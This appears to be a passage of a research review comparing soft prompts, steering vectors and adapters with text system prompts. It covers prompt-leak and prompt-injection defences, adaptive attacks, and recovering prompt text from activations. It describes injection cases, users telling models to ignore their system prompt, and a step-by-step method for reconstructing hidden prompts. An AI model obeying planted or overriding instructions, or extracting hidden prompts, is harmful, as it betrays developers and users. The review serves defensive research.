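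Removing a single rule is harder than replacing the whole prompt. Deleting a separate adapter removes every instruction in it, and no group of its 4.2 million numbers corresponds to "answer only questions about cooking". The developer could train the model further on answers about other subjects, but the model might still follow the old rule in situations the new examples don't cover. The developer could also add a text instruction that cancels the rule, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a distilled model may respond unpredictably to text about something it has already learned. The safest option is to delete the rule from the written prompt and distil the rest into the original model again, which is possible only if the developer has kept both the prompt and the original model.

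## How much of the original behaviour does each method keep?

Researchers can train a soft prompt, a steering vector or a LoRA adapter on the answers that a text prompt produces, then compare how well each one replaces that prompt. Three studies did this for at least two of the methods. The first row of the table gives word overlap with the original prompt's answers to the TruthfulQA questions, out of 100. The other rows give the usefulness score (RUS), out of 10. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

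| Study | Model | System prompts | Training for each prompt | Text prompt | Soft prompt | Steering vector | LoRA adapter | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pape and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 7 short ones | 640 questions | 37.06 | 40.32 | – | 40.88 | 18.07 |
| Cao and colleagues, equal training time | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 800 questions, about 27 minutes | 7.35 | 6.05 | 7.32 | 4.47 | 3.49 |
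| Cao and colleagues, soft prompt and adapter trained until they stopped improving | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 800 questions | 7.35 | 6.41 | 7.32 | 5.84 | 3.49 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50 | 31 minutes (soft prompt), 26 (vector) | 7.11–7.63 | 4.34 | 3.98 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 39 minutes (soft prompt), 30 (vector) | 7.13–7.59 | 5.34 | 4.36 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 50 | 12 minutes (vector) | 6.00–7.09 | – | 4.13 | – | – |

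The ranges in the last three rows come from four defences that keep the text prompt and add protective wording to it.

### Three studies, three rankings

Pape and colleagues found almost no difference between soft prompts and LoRA adapters. On their four datasets, the soft prompt's word overlap was between 0.6 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the adapter's. The adapters were about 328 times larger, but the extra parameters brought no visible benefit for these short prompts about style.

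Cao and colleagues found large differences. Their steering-vector method, SysVec, almost matched the text prompt, and the LoRA adapter came last. The raw scores understate the gap, because a model with no prompt already scores 3.49. It is more informative to calculate how much of the prompt's benefit each method keeps:

share kept = (score − score with no prompt) / (score with text prompt − score with no prompt)

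The soft prompt trained until it stopped improving kept (6.41 − 3.49) / (7.35 − 3.49) = 76% of the original behaviour. The adapter kept 61% and the steering vector 99%. With only as much training time as the vector, the soft prompt kept 66% and the adapter 25%. The adapter also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by around 5%.

However, this comparison varies both the training method and where the instruction is stored. Cao's group trained the vector on pairs of answers, one written with the prompt and one without, but trained the soft prompt and the adapter only to imitate the prompted answers. Some of the vector's lead may therefore come from the training method, and training a soft prompt on the same pairs would show how much.

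Yang and colleagues compared defences on their benchmark LeakBench, which has about 100 ordinary questions for each of 50 prompts. SysVec and prompt obfuscation both scored far below the defences that kept the prompt as text. SysVec scored 4.36 on Llama 3.1 8B, about three points lower than Cao's group reported for it on Llama 3 8B.

In LeakBench, which of the two replacements is more faithful depends on the measure. Prompt obfuscation had the higher RUS on both Llama models, but SysVec scored higher for similarity to the undefended application's answers, which covers accuracy, completeness, tone, sentiment and meaning. On Llama 3.1, the similarity scores were 5.58 for SysVec and 5.16 for prompt obfuscation.

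Keeping the text prompt doesn't guarantee useful answers either. The PromptKeeper defence leaves the prompt in place, checks whether each answer's probability looks normal for the application, and has the model write a new answer if it doesn't. Its RUS on Llama 3.1 was only 5.57. Yang's team explain that ordinary answers to open-ended questions vary so much that PromptKeeper mistakes many of them for leaks.

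### Why the results conflict

SysVec used GPT-4o as its judge and LeakBench used GPT-4.1, but this probably explains little of the three-point gap, because both judges gave text prompts similar scores (7.35 from GPT-4o and 7.13 to 7.59 from GPT-4.1).

The training questions probably matter more. Cao and colleagues tested SysVec on questions very similar to its training questions, because GPT-4o had written both sets. On 200 questions written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the scores were only 0.08 to 0.37 points lower. But Haiku received the same instructions as GPT-4o, so its questions may cover the same range of topics.

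Yang and colleagues trained prompt obfuscation on TruthfulQA questions for every application. A soft prompt can learn a style from these questions, but it would learn much less about planning a trip or correcting a program. The LeakBench score therefore shows how much of the original behaviour prompt obfuscation keeps after training on generic questions. A developer who collected questions suited to the application could expect a better result.

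SysVec's low score is harder to explain. Yang's team followed the settings in the original papers but didn't say which questions they used to train the vectors. They also used newer versions of Llama 3 and Mistral than Cao's group did, so the best settings may have changed. Cao's group found that adding the vector at an unsuitable layer could significantly reduce its usefulness.

Cao's group tested usefulness on only five applications, which are too few to show how often the method fails. The group later trained vectors for 20 more prompts but measured only how much they leaked.

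Researchers also tend to get better results from their own method, because they know how to adjust it and have more reason to do so. SysVec performed best in its developers' comparison. Yang's team compared existing defences with their own, which best balanced secrecy and usefulness.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) found the same pattern in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. They trained small models to imitate a system in which a second model, called a guard, replaces unsafe answers with a refusal. This task resembles the rule about cooking, because the model has to refuse some requests and answer others normally. On Llama 3.2 3B, soft prompts worked better than steering vectors and better than LoRA adapters with the same number of trainable parameters. However, the models were copying a guard's decisions rather than the behaviour produced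 by a written system prompt.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why the methods sometimes tie. It compares LoRA, whose changes to the model's activations can vary with the input, with a "shift adapter", which learns one direction and pushes the activations the same way for every input. On 17 tasks with three models that had no instruction tuning, the shift adapter scored 0.748 and LoRA 0.743, while the unmodified models scored 0.592. In a larger set of 18 models, the shared part of LoRA's changes pointed in much the same direction as the shift adapter, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.06 for an untrained adapter with random weights. LoRA may therefore gain little on many single tasks from treating each input differently, though this should matter more for a system prompt with exceptions.

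### What a sample of questions leaves out

All these methods learn from a finite set of examples, so any of them can miss a rule that rarely applies. Suppose the cooking assistant's prompt includes a rule to send anyone who has picked wild mushrooms to an expert before eating them, and one message in 1,000 triggers it. A random sample of 800 training messages has a 45% chance of containing no such message, and the developer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. If the prompt had 20 rules this rare, nine of them, on average, would have no example among the 800.

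An ordinary test would probably miss the same rule. With 200 test questions, the chance that none of them is about wild mushrooms is 82%. Even if the test matched real use exactly, a fall in RUS from 8 to 1 for that one message in 1,000 would lower the overall score by only 0.007.

A mathematical guarantee about the average doesn't solve this problem. Alfarra and colleagues prove such a guarantee using total variation distance, which is 0 when two systems give every answer the same probability and 1 when they never give the same answer. For any score φ between −1 and 1:

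|average φ of original − average φ of copy| ≤ 2 × total variation distance

Suppose the copy matches the original exactly on 999 messages and always breaks the rule on the message about mushrooms. Its average distance from the original is 0.001, so the average scores can differ by at most 0.002. That limit is very tight, but the copy still fails every time someone asks about wild mushrooms. For that message alone, the distance is 1 and the limit is 2, which is the largest difference possible, so the limit rules nothing out.

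One example may not be enough to teach the rule either. After training on a single warning about wild mushrooms, the model might warn people about all foraged food, or about supermarket mushrooms. The written rule specifies which foods the developer meant. The model will often generalise correctly without it, because it has already learned that some wild mushrooms are poisonous. Its earlier training doesn't help with an arbitrary rule, such as never suggesting a substitute for saffron.

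Writing training messages for each rule solves most of the problem for simple prompts, but not when rules affect each other. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and the developer may need examples showing which rule takes priority in each pair that can conflict.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a soft prompt needs enough capacity to represent a whole system prompt. Suppose there are N possible prompts, each of which produces different behaviour, and the soft prompt has k vectors of d numbers each. If every number lies between −R and R, and training can't distinguish values closer together than η, then:

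k × d ≥ ln N / ln(2R/η)

The bound is correct, but capacity probably isn't what limits these methods. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000^1,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 2^16,966. If each number in a soft prompt could take only two distinguishable values, 16,966 numbers would be enough to give every prompt its own code, and ten vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 40,960. Even a single steering vector of 4,096 numbers would have room if each number could take 18 distinguishable values. But the model may not be able to act on such a code, and training may not find the right one from a few hundred answers.

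### AREA: keeping the text and adding a soft prompt

AREA, the defence that Yang's team developed, avoids the need to relearn the prompt. It leaves the system prompt as text, adds an instruction not to reveal it, and places a soft prompt of eight vectors after that instruction. The soft prompt only has to make the model obey the instruction without changing its ordinary answers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

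loss = L_attention + 0.5 × L_refusal + L_usefulness

- L_attention = −ln(A_instruction / A_user). Each A is the average attention that the model gives to the tokens of the defensive instruction or of the user's message as it starts its answer. If the instruction's tokens get half as much attention as the user's, the loss is 0.69. If they get twice as much, it is −0.69. The researchers use only ordinary messages here, so that the soft prompt doesn't adapt to particular attacks.
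- L_refusal is the cross-entropy for a fixed refusal sentence, which the defensive instruction tells the model to give. It falls as the model becomes more likely to answer extraction attempts with that sentence.
- L_usefulness is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the defence and with it, measured on ordinary messages.

Training needed only 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 20 extraction requests, and took about nine minutes per prompt. The small sample matters less here than in prompt obfuscation, because the rule about mushrooms stays in the input even if no training message triggers it. The soft prompt could still interfere with a rare rule, since L_usefulness compares answers only on the training questions.

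Each loss was necessary. Without L_usefulness, the model produced incoherent text. Without L_refusal, it often revealed part of the prompt when explaining its refusals. Without L_attention, it sometimes refused and then followed the attacker's request in the same answer.

On LeakBench, AREA greatly reduced the leakage score (PLS) compared with the defensive instruction alone and lowered usefulness only moderately:

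| Model | PLS, instruction only | PLS, AREA | RUS, instruction only | RUS, AREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.73 | 1.57 | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.14 | 1.40 | 7.64 | 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.76 | 2.06 | 6.64 | 6.27 |

SysVec leaked slightly less than AREA on all three models, and prompt obfuscation leaked slightly less on the two models where the team tested it. But AREA scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher than both on RUS.

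Yang and colleagues also tried AREA and prompt obfuscation on three agents built with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One agent played a character and had a short prompt, one ran a simulation game with a long list of rules, and one looked up information in a knowledge base. Both defences reduced leaks in multi-turn conversations. Prompt obfuscation preserved the character's behaviour but not the game's, and the third agent no longer used its knowledge base reliably. With AREA, all three agents worked about as well as they did without a defence.

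This supports the idea that rules are harder to replace than style, but the test put prompt obfuscation at a disadvantage. The agent software accepted only text, so the researchers converted the soft prompts into ordinary tokens. When Pape and colleagues compared the two forms on TruthfulQA, word overlap was 33.00 for prompts made of ordinary tokens and 40.32 for soft prompts. Unconverted soft prompts might therefore have kept more of the game's rules. The conversion mattered less for AREA, because the original prompt remained as text.

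### AREA against an attacker who adapts

AREA keeps the prompt in the input, so an attacker who overcomes the defence can still copy the prompt. Yang's team first wrote requests aimed at AREA's weak points, such as long distracting passages and demands for encoded text. On Llama 3.1 8B, these requests produced PLS scores of only 1.00 to 1.34.

GPT-4.1 was then used to improve the attacks over 100 rounds, with five new requests in each. In the most realistic version, the attacker saw only the answers and used a model to guess which ones contained leaked text. AREA's leakage rose slightly but stayed well below that of an undefended prompt. SysVec and prompt obfuscation leaked less than AREA.

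AREA did much worse when the researchers used the real prompt to select the attack that had leaked the most. The leaked text's similarity in meaning to the prompt rose to about 0.67 (out of 1) after 90 rounds. The defensive instruction alone had averaged 0.68 in the main test, but across many attacks, not just the best one. Most of the leaked text paraphrased the prompt or described it in general terms.

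A real attacker has no copy of the prompt and couldn't choose this way, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit for that set of requests. The leaked text would still be among the attacker's 500 answers, and an attacker might find it by looking for content that recurs, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did. Reducing the weight of L_usefulness from 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6 restored much of the protection, but a lower weight also lets the model's answers differ more from the original ones.

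## Do these methods resist prompt injection?

A model can still disobey an instruction that is hidden from the user. A soft prompt or steering vector makes the cooking assistant more likely to refuse questions about chess, but a user can override this rule by writing something that shifts the next-token probabilities toward an answer by more than the rule shifts them away.

A text prompt may resist prompt injection better than these alternatives. Many providers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks any documents. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that this is only a learned habit. Providers teach it with text, so it may not extend to learned vectors in the system prompt's position. A steering vector has no position or label, and when an instruction is in the weights, the user's message may contain the only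 explicit instruction in the input. Moving a rule out of text could therefore make it easier to override, but it could also make it harder, because a vector or a changed weight acts on every token, whatever the user writes.

### Attacks by users and attacks in documents

In direct injection, the user is the attacker. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2023 case in which a car dealership's chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. In 2025, a developer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues on a GitHub project, and instructions hidden in one issue made it publish data from the developer's private files.

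A defence against indirect injection teaches the model to obey the user and ignore instructions in documents. This does nothing to stop a hostile user and can even help one. For example, the "sandwich" defence repeats the user's request after the document so that the model doesn't lose track of it, which means it also repeats any attack in that request.

If a developer instead labeled the user's messages as untrusted, like documents, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text would ignore ordinary requests too. Most research on injection concerns documents, but developers who hide a system prompt are usually worried about users.

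### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early defence called Jatmo, which fine-tunes a base model on a single task without ever stating the task as an instruction. The model learns to do the task but not to follow instructions in general, so a planted instruction has little effect.

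Jatmo's method resembles a fine-tuned instruction, but context distillation doesn't give the same protection. It normally starts with a model that already follows instructions, and the model keeps that ability. Jatmo requires a separate model for every task, though, and none of these models can serve as a general assistant.

StruQ, developed by Sizhe Chen and others, trains a model to follow instructions only from trusted messages. The developer puts documents in a separate type of message. Half of the training examples contain planted instructions, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given without them.

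*SecAlign* (2024) added examples of answers the model should avoid. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind the SysVec steering vectors, to train the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to the planted one.

After this training, the model sometimes returned an empty answer when there was no document yet. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, traced this serious side effect to the position of the planted instructions. SecAlign always put them at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's real request.

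The team measured the damage with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants use tools for tasks such as banking and email. With planted instructions only at the end, Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks, because the defence against hostile documents had taught it to disregard its user. Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning raised the completion rate to 84.5%.

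Meta-SecAlign includes this correction and has the model write its own training answers so that it doesn't pick up another model's style. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a benchmark of short text tasks. Across eight tests of usefulness, the largest loss was 2.7 percentage points.

### When the attacker adapts

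Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, the success rate was 96%, compared with the 2% reported for fixed attacks. StruQ failed in every case tested.

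The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so these figures don't measure how often a casual attacker would succeed. But they show that a low attack success rate against fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. None of the 12 defences was a soft prompt or a steering vector.

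Training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed to protect image recognition systems. Adversarial training, which searches for new attacks against the model while it learns, gave those systems some real protection. Two methods from 2026 improve on Meta-SecAlign, one through more detailed feedback and the other partly through adversarial training.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, adapted on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer to an input with a planted instruction, and a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. In context distillation, the teacher sees something extra, the system prompt. In SecOPD, it sees less than the student, because its input leaves out the planted instruction. Each token of the student's answer gets a score:

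score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to end an answer about biodiversity with a sentence about winter. The student gives the word "winter" a probability of 50%, but the teacher, whose input doesn't include the instruction, gives it 0.1%. The word's score is ln(0.001/0.5) = −6.2, so training strongly reduces its probability. A word about biodiversity with probabilities of 50% from the teacher and 40% from the student scores +0.22. The model can therefore learn to drop the planted sentence and keep the rest, whereas DPO can only mark a whole answer as preferred or rejected.

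Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, kept preference training but changed what it compares the model with. The loss has the same form as SysVec's:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(w) / p₀(w)) − ln(p(r) / p₀(r))])

Again, w is the preferred answer and r the rejected one. p is the probability that the model being trained gives each answer when the input contains a planted instruction. In DPO, p₀ is the original model's probability for the same input, so DPO rewards the model for being somewhat better than a model that is easy to attack. In SecPO, p₀ is the original model's probability when the input is clean.

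For example, suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 90% when attacked, but 60% and 0.1% when the input is clean. Partway through training, the new model gives them 50% and 10% when attacked. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.43 and the SecPO loss is 0.96. The DPO loss is lower because it measures the new model's large improvement over the original model under attack, while the SecPO loss measures how far the new model still is from the original model's behavior on clean input. SecPO therefore adjusts the weights about 1.75 times as strongly.

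SecPO also uses adversarial training. For each example, another model makes up to 240 attempts to find an attack that works on the current version. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B. The team then reused the resulting attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives percentages for that model:

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: success of fixed attacks | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
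| AgentDojo: success within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| SEP: success within 800 adaptive attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| SEP: success of an attacker model trained against each version | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |

Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks, while SecPO stopped most of them without making the model less useful. Planted instructions that closely resembled the user's task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis in a medical case, succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

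On the same Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, where SecOPD faced only fixed attacks, it did little better than Meta-SecAlign, with attack success rates of 4.7% and 5.5% respectively. Its average usefulness matched the undefended model's, but when Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved, they found that SecOPD's model had switched to an unrelated problem or corrupted its final answer in 20 of them.

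These results are a large advance on 2025, but independent researchers still need to confirm them. Several researchers worked on both methods, and they ran the tests themselves using automated attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, human attackers did better than automated search. The 8.8% for SecPO on AgentDojo is seven successes in 80 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 17%. Peng and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection, and they expect stronger attacks.

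Neither method is meant to stop a hostile user. Ideally, a model trained with SecPO would respond to clean inputs exactly as the original model did. An input counts as clean if the document contains no planted instruction, even if the user is hostile, so this ideal model would be as easy for a user to override as the original.

### Five learned vectors

DefensiveTokens are a soft prompt trained with StruQ's objective. The provider trains five vectors to go before the whole input, without changing the model's weights. A developer can include them when the model will read untrusted documents and leave them out otherwise. They don't replace the system prompt, which stays in the input as text.

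Chen and colleagues tested the vectors on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the four models, in percent. The text reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the data. The StruQ results are for the version trained as a LoRA adapter.

| Measure | No defence | Text reminder | DefensiveTokens | StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: success of handwritten attacks | 74.6 | 58.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
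| SEP: success of handwritten attacks | 79.6 | 73.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| InjecAgent (tool use): attack success | 26.6 | 33.3 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| AlpacaFarm: success of optimised attacks | 95.2 | 97.9 | 48.8 | 38.4 |
| AlpacaFarm: usefulness | 29.8 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 29.6 |

Five vectors protected against handwritten attacks nearly as well as retraining did, while a written warning hardly helped. The vectors did not change usefulness on AlpacaFarm, measured as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's, and lowered a similar score on SEP by about one point. Optimised attacks, which use the model's gradients and the vectors themselves, still succeeded about half the time, but the rate varied between models, with 24.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 73.6% on Qwen2.5 7B.

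The vectors seem to work because they aren't limited to the embeddings of real words. On Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of the numbers in a vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token's embedding. Their position also matters. Five vectors trained for the end of the input blocked all the handwritten attacks but reduced the model's usefulness from 29.1% to 5.1%.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test DefensiveTokens, but they broke StruQ completely. DefensiveTokens are trained on the same kind of examples as StruQ, with the same objective, so a determined attacker could probably defeat them too. Their five vectors may also be too few for stronger training, because training them with SecAlign's objective reduced the model's usefulness more than training them with StruQ's did. Like the SecAlign methods, DefensiveTokens protect against attacks in documents but not attacks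 by users.

### Steering against a hostile user

The RePS experiments are a rare direct comparison of steering vectors and text prompts when users try to override an instruction. Wu and colleagues took 20 behaviours that a program can check for, similar to including a telephone number, and tried to suppress each one with either a system prompt forbidding it or a steering vector applied in reverse. The user then told the model to ignore its system prompt.

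The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the model avoids the behaviour with how relevant and fluent its responses are. The team applied the vector at one layer at a time, and the 9B model has two scores because they tried two layers.

| Model | System prompt before the user's message | System prompt after it | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 or 0.518 |
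| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

The prompts did worse on larger models, which Wu and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The vector resisted attacks much better than the prompts on the two largest models. On the 9B model, it beat the prompt at one layer but not at the other, so the layer needs to be chosen carefully.

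In another attack on the 12B model, the user's message included many examples of the forbidden behaviour. The vector again did much better than a system prompt in the usual position, but only about as well as one placed after the user's message.

Prompts worked better in a separate test with ordinary concepts, in which the researchers rewrote users' requests to draw out the concept the model was supposed to avoid. On Gemma-3-27B, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. The vector's advantage therefore depends on how the user tries to override the instruction. The attacks the vector resisted better were aimed at system prompts, and the researchers did not adapt them to the vector. Each vector also had to suppress only one behaviour, which is much easier than enforcing a whole system prompt.

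A vector that makes the model favour the developer in general would be more useful, but it may be hard to find. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) tested a candidate on a conflict in which the system prompt required fewer than five words and the user asked for more than 30. The vector made the model follow instructions more strongly, whether they came from the developer or the user.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had more success by keeping the text prompt and changing how much influence it has. Their method, V-Steer, alters the vectors that attention mixes together. If an attention step gives the developer's instruction a weight of 0.2 and a conflicting user request 0.6, doubling the vectors at the developer's tokens and halving those at the user's has the same effect as changing the weights to 0.4 and 0.3. V-Steer makes such changes only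 where the user's text contributes more than the developer's to the first word of the answer.

In one set of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt 4.9% of the time with no intervention, 31.7% with an added sentence emphasizing that the rule must be followed, and 92.0% with V-Steer. These were plain contradictions, such as a system prompt asking for English and a user asking for French, rather than attacks designed to defeat the method. V-Steer also works only if the conflicting parts of the input are identified, which is harder in a real conversation. The system prompt remains as text, so it could still leak.

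### Steering against planted instructions

For indirect injection, the best-tested steering method is one by Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*. It looks for a direction in the activations that makes the model treat text as an instruction, then subtracts that direction at every token that comes from a tool, such as the text of an email or web page:

new h = (length of h) × (h − s × d) / (length of h − s × d)

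Here d is the direction and s is the strength. The last step restores the activation's original length. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and s is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and restoring the length of 5 gives (0, 5), which has no component along d. The method doesn't change the system prompt or the user's message.

Russinovich accepted a direction only if subtracting it reduced obedience to planted instructions and adding it increased obedience. Four of the five models passed both tests. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, already had 100% obedience, so adding the direction couldn't increase it. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised obedience from 13.5% to 55.8%. These results are good evidence that the direction affects whether a model obeys and isn't just correlated with obedience.

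CounterSteer reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from between 10% and 49% on undefended models to between 0.6% and 7.9%. The models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, though performance dropped more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Attacks that had succeeded in an earlier public contest failed in all 2,052 trials.

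CounterSteer treats all tool text alike, so unlike a detector, it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But its strength is fixed, and some blandly worded instructions still got through. It was also less effective when the attacker changed a detail, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than the model's choice of tool. The model seems to choose such details later, as it writes them, and steering at that stage didn't help either.

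### Has anyone tried to override a hidden prompt?

Prompt obfuscation and SysVec replace the system prompt with vectors, so their resistance to hostile users matters most here, but the published tests are about prompt leaks. Yang and colleagues measured how much each method leaked and how useful it remained, and they defined the attacker's only goal as extracting the prompt. Pape's and Cao's groups also designed their attacks to extract it. None of them measured how often a user could make a cooking assistant with a hidden prompt discuss chess. AREA's tests also measured whether it protects a prompt from leaking, not whether users could break the prompt's other rules.

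The closest evidence comes from a test by Cao's group, in which a model steered by SysVec usually followed an added request to answer in French. The request didn't conflict with the hidden prompt, so the test wasn't an attempt to override it. It does show that the steered model still follows new instructions, some of which could come from an attacker.

RePS gives some reason to expect steering vectors to resist prompt injection better than text does, but each of its vectors suppressed only one behaviour. A SysVec vector has to produce a whole role with its exceptions, and it is trained on ordinary questions, which may include no attempts to break the rules. It is harder to predict how well soft prompts would resist injection. The model divides its attention between them and the user's message, as it does with a text prompt, but training can give them much more influence than any word has.

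For a fair test, researchers would store the same prompt in all four forms and first check which rules each version follows without an attack. If a version already fails to follow the rule about chess, they can't use it to test whether that rule resists attack. They would then let an attacker adapt to each version separately, since an attack developed against text may not exploit a vector's weaknesses.

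## Can text be recovered from soft prompts, steering vectors and activations?

An attacker with white-box access can try to recover text from a model's internal numbers. If a text prompt produced those numbers, there is an original text to find, and the attacker can check whether a guess is right. Soft prompts and steering vectors are trained for their effect and need not come from any text. If no text produced them, the attacker can only look for words that describe what they do.

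### Why activations identify a text

Several operations inside a transformer can give the same output for different inputs, so it seems likely that two prompts could sometimes end in the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their proof starts from the difference between two prompts:

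d(θ) = ‖r(s, θ) − r(s′, θ)‖²

Here s and s′ are two different prompts, θ is the model's weights, r is the activation at the last token, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If d is 0, the prompts have the same activation.

With standard components, d is real-analytic, which means it is a very smooth kind of function. Unless such a function is 0 everywhere, a point chosen at random has zero probability of making it 0. For example, x² − 1 is 0 only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random between −5 and 5 has zero probability of being exactly either one. For any two prompts, the researchers could construct weights that give different activations, so d isn't 0 everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability 1, and the researchers showed that ordinary training can't make those activations match.

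The proof doesn't cover rounding in real computers, so the team also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches in any of the models they tested. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits produced no matches either.

The theorem guarantees that activations differ, but not by how much. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of activations was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. If an attacker's copy of the activations contains errors larger than the gap between two prompts' activations, the attacker may not be able to tell those prompts apart.

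### Recovering the text one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. It relies on the fact that the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Suppose activations have two numbers, the vocabulary contains only "Answer", "only" and "chess", and an attacker has obtained the activations (2, 1) and (4, 0) from a two-token prompt:

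1. The attacker runs the model on each token alone. "Answer" gives (2, 1), "only" gives (1, 1) and "chess" gives (0, 3), so the first token is "Answer".
2. The attacker keeps "Answer" and tries each token after it. "Answer Answer" gives (3, 3), "Answer only" gives (4, 0) and "Answer chess" gives (1, 2), so the second token is "only".

For a longer prompt, the attacker repeats this round for each token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering the ten-token cooking instruction takes at most 1.28 million trials, compared with about 10^51 for trying every possible ten-token sequence.

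SipIt usually needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 tokens, at each position.

The attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of the prompt. In principle, the last activation alone identifies the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

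Ordinary users never see activations, but other parties might. Some systems run a model's first layers on one computer and send the activations to another, and some let an outside auditor inspect activations for signs of unsafe behaviour. A server may also store intermediate results for a system prompt to avoid processing the same text for every user. A developer therefore can't hide a text prompt by deleting the words and keeping only the activations.

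### Longer prompts and imperfect matches

Dong, Meng and colleagues had already recovered much longer prompts, though not exactly, in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (July 2025). They search for input vectors that reproduce the activations, instead of testing tokens one by one, then replace each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. The search becomes unstable when the activations come from a deep layer, because the gradients grow enormously on the way back to the input. The team solved this by writing each input vector as a weighted sum of about 4,000 fixed directions and adjusting only the weights.

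*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) uses a similar search but works through the prompt one position at a time. At each position, the attack adjusts a vector until it reproduces the activation, then tests the tokens nearest to that vector and keeps the first one that fits. On the small GPT-2 model, testing up to 10,000 candidates instead of 2,000 and doubling the number of search steps raised the share of prompts recovered perfectly from 66.9% to 97.5%. The attack recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors were common function words.

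The table gives the main results. Every attack in it had access to the model's weights and to the activations at all positions. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of the real tokens that the attack recovered with the share of its output that was correct.

| Study | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | Every token correct |
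| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 50 of 10 tokens | Every token correct |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, middle layer | 479 of up to 63 tokens | 31.7% recovered perfectly; F1 69.1 |
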